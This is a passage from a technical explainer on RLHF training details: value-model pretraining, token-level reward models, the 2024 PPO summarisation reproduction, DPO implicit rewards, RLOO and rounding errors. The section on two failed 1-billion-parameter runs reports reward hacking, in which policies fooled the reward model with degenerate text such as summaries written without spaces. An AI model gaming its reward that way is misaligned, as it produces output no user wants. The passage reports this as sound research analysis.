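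Their remedy, VC-PPO, begins with "value pretraining". They keep the policy fixed, let it write answers, and train the value model on the rewards these answers actually earn. During the PPO stage that follows, the value model learns with λ = 1, so the final reward reaches every token undiminished, while the policy uses a λ slightly below 1 to reduce noise. With VC-PPO, the answers no longer shrank, and scores on American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) problems rose. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, plain PPO solved 5.6% and VC-PPO 41.9%. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO reached 48.8%, against 38.9% for GRPO, a method that replaces the value model with the average reward of several answers to the same problem.

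These experiments do not fully separate the two changes. A run with value pretraining and λ = 1 for both models reached 29.4%, but there is no run that changes λ and omits the pretraining. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, also at ByteDance, supply this comparison. They still start the value model from a reward model, but train it for 50 steps before the policy starts to learn. Their full method, which has seven changes to PPO, scores 60 on the 2024 AIME. Without value pretraining it scores 11, the largest loss from removing any one change, and plain PPO scores 5. They also let the policy's λ grow with the length l of the answer:

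λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 × l)

This gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.9975 for 8,000. Removing this change lowers the score to 45.

The Tülu 3 developers adopted five details from the 2024 study: the copied value model, no dropout, reshuffling the prompts after each pass, a penalty for a missing EOS token, and whitened advantages. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, they then compared a value model copied from a general reward model with one copied from the language model they were about to train, using six strengths of the KL penalty. Starting from the reward model gave the highest GSM8K score and higher averages across their other tests. But the answers had at most 1,024 tokens, and neither starting point included value pretraining. The result shows that a reward model can be the better starting point without value pretraining, which is consistent with the ByteDance experiments showing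 that such pretraining helps.

### Reward models that also work in the middle

Nikulkov, at Meta, changed the reward model instead. The study first measured how well ordinary reward models judge unfinished texts. Seven such models picked the better of two complete answers 84 to 94% of the time, according to the preference labels. With only the first half of each answer, they were right 48 to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The low scores that Huang and colleagues had noticed before the EOS token are therefore also nearly useless for telling a good unfinished text from a bad one.

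Nikulkov's method adds two terms to the reward model's loss, one pulling each token's score towards the final score and the other pulling it towards the next token's score. Both terms treat their targets as fixed, so the final score does not drift towards the poorer early ones. The loss is lowest when each score equals the expected final score given the text so far, which is what a value model should predict. Accuracy at the halfway point rose to 88.9% for the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, and accuracy on complete answers stayed about the same. The gain was smaller in some of the smaller models, one of which reached only 57.6%.

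Such a model can serve as both the reward model and the value model. In PPO with an 8-billion-parameter model, using it for both without further training cut peak memory by 27% and time per step by 19%, with similar reward scores on new prompts. Nikulkov had to move the KL penalty from its usual place in the reward into the loss, because a model that predicts only the final score can't predict the penalties along the way. Answers had at most 1,024 tokens, so the experiment does not show whether the method would prevent the collapse that Yuan and colleagues saw in longer reasoning.

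### Which details suit longer texts

By 2026, many developers of reasoning models avoided the problem by training without a value model. According to *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), the usual method now is to compare several answers to the same prompt. Researchers who keep the value model often start it from the policy, since tasks with checkable answers need no reward model. In *Le Critique* (2026), the value model is a copy of the policy with a random output layer, pretrained for only 20 steps. *VASPO* (2026) uses the VAPO pretraining procedure for two passes over the data. Shen and colleagues pretrain on answers from several policies of different strengths, because a single starting policy produces too few long, correct answers. With this pretraining, their largest model averaged 87.3 on five benchmarks, compared with 85.1 for a modern version of GRPO.

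The copied value model and the shared λ of 0.95 are thus the parts of the 2024 recipe that depend most on short summaries. Generating a fixed number of tokens wastes little computation when the limit is 53, but with a limit of 8,000 it would spend much of the computation on text that the code then deletes. Cutting a post at its last paragraph makes sense for Reddit stories but could remove the question from a prompt that ends with it.

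The rules on padding, dropout and the position of the score apply at any length because they follow from how the loss and the probability ratio work. A penalty for unfinished text is also useful more widely, but its size has to fit the reward scale. Before PPO starts, a developer can score a sample of finished SFT outputs and set the penalty below the lowest score.

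## Results of the 2024 runs, and reuse of the code and models

Huang and colleagues ran the full pipeline for every combination of model size and seed, on machines with eight H100 GPUs. They trained each SFT model and each reward model for one pass over its data, and each policy generated a million summaries during PPO. They used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chat model, instead of people to judge the final summaries. They gave it a post with the policy's summary and the poster's own in random order, and asked it to choose the one that better covered the important points without irrelevant details.

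### Gains with model size

For the SFT models, the team used ROUGE, a rough measure because it gives little credit to a good summary in different words from the reference. Larger models scored higher, as they had at OpenAI. The reward models also improved with size:

| Parameters | Agreement with labellers, Reddit posts | Agreement with labellers, news articles | Agreement with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
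| 1 billion | 62.8% | 62.7% | about 40% |
| 2.8 billion | 66.9% | 66.5% | 72.6% |
| 6.9 billion | 68.9% | 68.6% | 76.7% |

The reward models' accuracy on Reddit posts rose by about 2.2 percentage points per doubling of size from the smallest model to the largest, close to the 1.8 points that OpenAI reported. Chance does not explain the differences between sizes, because the standard deviation across seeds was at most 0.4 points. Accuracy rose faster between the smallest and middle models (2.8 points per doubling) than between the middle and largest (1.5), but three sizes are too few to show whether the gains were levelling off. The results on news articles are encouraging because the reward models had trained only on Reddit posts.

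Accuracy also varied with the labellers' confidence. The 6.9-billion-parameter model agreed with them on 76.5% of comparisons with a confidence value of 9, the highest, but also on 79.5% of those with a value of 1. Huang and colleagues took 1 to mean very low confidence and found this puzzling. The scale more likely runs from certainty that one summary is better to certainty that the other is. The value 5 never occurs, and accuracy falls from both ends towards the middle, to 58.9% at 4 and 58.1% at 6.

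The smallest reward model's figure of 40% is harder to explain because it is worse than guessing. Huang and colleagues concluded that this model had learned preferences contrary to GPT-3.5's. But when Hugging Face later trained a policy against a released reward model of this size, GPT-3.5 chose the new policy's summaries more often than the SFT model's. That would be surprising if the reward model mostly disagreed with GPT-3.5.

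After PPO, the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy had a win rate of nearly 80%. OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter policy reached about 70%, but its judges were people, so the higher figure doesn't show that the new policy was better. The paper's abstract also reports that the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter policies outperform OpenAI's released model, which has only 1.3 billion parameters and started from a different pretrained model. This result makes a serious fault in the new pipeline unlikely, but it doesn't show that the pipeline is as good as OpenAI's at equal model size. The abstract doesn't claim that the 1-billion-parameter policy, the closest in size, outperforms OpenAI's model.

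### Two runs that fooled the reward model

Some of the smallest policies did badly. In two runs with 1 billion parameters, the KL divergence from the SFT model reached about 50 and 85. With β at 0.05, the penalty for this drift was about 2.5 and 4.25 points. High scores from the reward model outweighed the penalty, so both runs ended with a higher total reward than the others. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time. One policy had learned to write without spaces, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

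As Huang and colleagues note, PPO worked as an optimiser in these runs. It maximised the reward, but the reward model gave high scores to text that no reader would want. OpenAI had deliberately produced the same over-optimisation by weakening the KL penalty, but here it appeared at the standard setting and only for some seeds. A team that trained one small model could have missed the problem or concluded that the whole method fails. The failed runs also lower the results for the smallest size, so the improvement with model size looks steeper than it is among successful runs.

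The total reward can't reveal such a failure. *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for PPO in Hugging Face's TRL library, tells developers that this number should keep rising if training is working. Both failed runs would pass that test. The high KL was a warning sign, and reading a few summaries would have confirmed the failure.

### Whitening and summary length

The team also tested reward whitening, the rescaling step from OpenAI's 2019 code. Policies trained with it wrote shorter summaries and had lower win rates. Among summaries of similar length, policies trained with and without whitening performed about equally well.

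Huang and colleagues do not explain why whitening shortens the text, but the formula suggests a possible reason. If summaries have 30 tokens, with a reward of 3 on the last token and 0 on the rest, the mean reward per token is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.54. Whitening with the mean restored turns the final 3 into about 5.5 and each 0 into −0.09. Each additional token now carries a small penalty, which favors shorter summaries. This applies only once scores are positive, because negative scores give each additional token a small positive reward instead.

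Length also complicates the comparison between PPO and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), because PPO policies produced longer summaries and longer summaries won more often. The team therefore grouped summaries by the ratio of their length to that of the reference. PPO was ahead of SFT at every length, so its advantage does not come from length alone. OpenAI had reached the same conclusion with human judges. It remains unclear whether longer summaries won because GPT-3.5 is biased toward longer text or because they were more informative.

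For each token in a fine-tuned model's summary, the team also checked whether the pretrained model would have ranked that token first at the same point. It did for most tokens, and the differences were concentrated at the beginning and the end. Huang and colleagues infer that the ability to summarise comes mostly from pretraining. This is plausible, but in this check the pretrained model was given the opening that the fine-tuned model generated. Without that opening, the pretrained model does not summarise the post at all, so a few changed tokens at the start can have a large effect.

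### The reward hidden in DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It uses the same loss as a reward model, but computes the score from the policy's own probabilities:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / πSFT(y|x)]

A DPO policy can also serve as an implicit reward model. Huang and colleagues trained DPO models on the same comparisons as the ordinary reward models, in the same order and at the same learning rate, with β set to 0.05. On the validation data, the implicit rewards matched labellers' choices less often than the ordinary reward models did, for all three model sizes and all four seeds.

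They suggest three possible causes. A reward model's loss applies only at the EOS token, while DPO's applies to every token. DPO's loss also contains β, which reward modelling does not have. Finally, DPO may be harder to optimise, because a reward model can change its score through one output layer, while DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens. With β at 0.05, a score difference of 1.76, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 85%, requires the log ratios of the two summaries to differ by 1.76 / 0.05 = 35. If the whole change fell on one summary of 30 tokens, each token's probability would have to change by a factor of about 3.

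During training, DPO's implicit rewards generally fell for the chosen summaries as well as the rejected ones. The policy became less likely to write the summaries people preferred, but the loss still improved as long as the rejected ones became even less likely.

Later work found the same gap in accuracy, including Nikulkov's 2026 study and *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026), which compared the two kinds of model on newly generated text. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin and colleagues (2026) use theory and experiments to argue that implicit reward models rely more on superficial cues from particular tokens, so they often generalise worse when the wording changes, and sometimes even on data like their training data. This explanation is closest to the first of the three suggested causes. However,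 a less accurate implicit reward does not by itself make DPO a worse way to train a policy, and the 2024 study reports no win rates for its DPO models.

### The released models and RLOO

The release consists of 36 models, one for each combination of three sizes, three training stages and four seeds, and their training logs. The models are in nine repositories under the cleanrl account on Hugging Face's site. Other developers mostly use the SFT and reward models rather than the final PPO models. One listing shows 785 downloads for the 1-billion-parameter SFT model and 722 for the reward model of that size, but only 2 to 4 for each PPO model. The page for that SFT model, cleanrl's *EleutherAI_pythia-1b-deduped__sft__tldr*, lists 19 models fine-tuned from it but has no instructions for using it.

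Hugging Face soon reused the models to test REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), a simpler alternative to PPO that Ahmadian and colleagues at the AI company Cohere had proposed. RLOO has no value model. The policy generates several summaries of the same post, and the advantage of each is its reward minus the average reward of the others. If four summaries receive rewards of 1, 2, 5 and 8, the first has an advantage of 1 − 5 = −4. This advantage applies to the whole summary, not to each token separately.

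According to Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024), RLOO used 50 to 70% less GPU memory than PPO and ran two to three times as fast. RLOO drops only the value model, one of PPO's four models, but this saves more than a quarter of the memory because training the value model also takes memory for gradients and Adam's running averages. With GPT-4 as the judge, the 6.9-billion-parameter RLOO policy had a win rate of 78.7%. At 1 billion parameters, RLOO raised the win rate from 21.3% for the SFT model to 40.1%.

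The post also states that RLOO consistently outperforms DPO. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (2025), a broader comparison, casts doubt on this as a general rule. It tested 17 methods on the same summarisation task and on a dialogue task, and searched for good settings for each. DPO and REINFORCE, the older algorithm on which RLOO builds, were among the consistently best methods, but PPO was not.

### Rounding errors in the probability ratio

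The RLOO experiments exposed a numerical problem that also affects PPO. Hugging Face's code computed each token's probability once during generation and again during training, and the two results differed slightly because of rounding. The probability ratios were therefore not exactly 1 before the first update, as also happens with dropout. In a short example, the ratios were within 0.00002 of 1 in 32-bit arithmetic and between 0.99 and 1.01 in a 16-bit format called fp16. In bf16, another 16-bit format with fewer significant digits, they ranged from 0.89 to 1.09. The 2024 study used bf16 for part of its calculations, as is common for large models.

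PPO clips each token's ratio separately at 0.8 and 1.2, so errors of this size rarely matter. RLOO multiplies the ratios of all tokens in a summary, so the errors accumulate. Hugging Face found that clipping removed about 3% of the training data in PPO but 20 to 40% in RLOO. The share hardly changed with more policy updates per batch, which suggests that the clipping came from rounding rather than real changes in the policy.

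The post's numerical illustration of this is wrong. It reports a ratio of 12.19 for a whole sequence because it adds up ten log probabilities from generation but only nine from training. With the same nine tokens in both sums, the ratio is about 0.98, which PPO would not clip. The explanation still holds for longer texts. Suppose rounding shifts each token's log probability independently, with a standard deviation of 0.05 as in the example. Over 30 tokens, the sum of these shifts has a standard deviation of 0.27, and the ratio falls outside the band from 0.8 to 1.2 for nearly half of all summaries. Clipping removes the gradient on only one side of the band, depending on the sign of the advantage, so about 23% of summaries would contribute no gradient. This is within the range that Hugging Face observed.

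Researchers now call such differences the training-inference mismatch, which has become more important as reasoning models write longer answers. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares PPO's ratio clipping with an alternative called DPPO in five large experiments. In all five, training with ratio clipping was less stable and ended with lower performance. DPPO still helped when other techniques had already reduced the mismatch, so numerical errors are probably not the only reason ratio clipping does worse.

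### One SFT model and three judges

Hugging Face also rewrote the PPO code in TRL on the basis of the 2024 study and tested it with the released 1-billion-parameter models. The commands in Hugging Face's *RLOO Trainer*, the documentation for the RLOO code, name the same SFT model as those for PPO. The model's cleanrl repository has only three commits in its history, so the experiments very likely started from identical weights. Hugging Face used a different GPT judge each time:

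| Judge | SFT model | After reinforcement learning | Gain | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 34.4% | 53.2% | 18.8 points | RLOO |
| GPT-4 | 21.3% | 40.1% | 18.8 points | RLOO |
| GPT-4o mini | 33.0% | 64.7% | 31.7 points | PPO |

The same SFT model thus won 21% of comparisons with one judge and about a third with the other two. The GPT-3.5 figures come from 1,000 summaries and have a margin of error of about 3 points, so a 13-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The evaluations may also have differed in their instructions to the judge or in how they sampled the summaries. Whatever the cause, win rates from different evaluations here can't be compared directly. That includes the results for the 6.9-billion-parameter models, where GPT-3.5 was the judge for PPO's win rate of nearly 80% and GPT-4 was the judge for RLOO's 78.7%.

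RLOO's gain was the same with two judges, which suggests that differences within one evaluation are more reliable than absolute scores. PPO's larger gain hints that it may work better than RLOO at this model size, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini rated the SFT model almost equally. But there is only one run of each method, and the RLOO run used a weaker KL penalty (0.03 instead of 0.05).

### PPO in TRL by 2026

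The new TRL code scores unfinished summaries differently from the 2024 study. The study replaced their scores with −1, whereas Hugging Face now subtracts a fixed penalty. With a penalty of 1, an unfinished summary that would have scored −6 gets −7 instead of −1, so leaving a summary unfinished no longer improves a bad score.

The other difference is Adam's epsilon. TRL's default is 10⁻⁸ instead of 10⁻⁵, and the command for the PPO test does not change it. The successful run suggests that the small Pythia model can be trained with this value. It provides little evidence about larger models, where the 2023 study found that optimizer differences caused instability.

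PPO is no longer central to TRL. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) describes a library with more than 75 training methods and 3 million downloads a month. Its stable part includes supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling, DPO, RLOO and GRPO. PPO is in the experimental part, where Hugging Face does not promise a stable interface. Hugging Face attributes the wider shift away from PPO first to DPO and then to methods such as GRPO that often use automatic checks of mathematics and code as the reward. LLaMA-Factory, another open training tool, still uses TRL's PPO code.

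In July 2026, most of the PPO defaults still matched the 2024 study, including the learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, the KL coefficient of 0.05, the clipping range of 0.2 and the λ of 0.95. The default response length was also still the 53 tokens chosen for Reddit summaries. A chat model trained with this code won't learn to write answers longer than a few sentences unless the user raises that limit before training.
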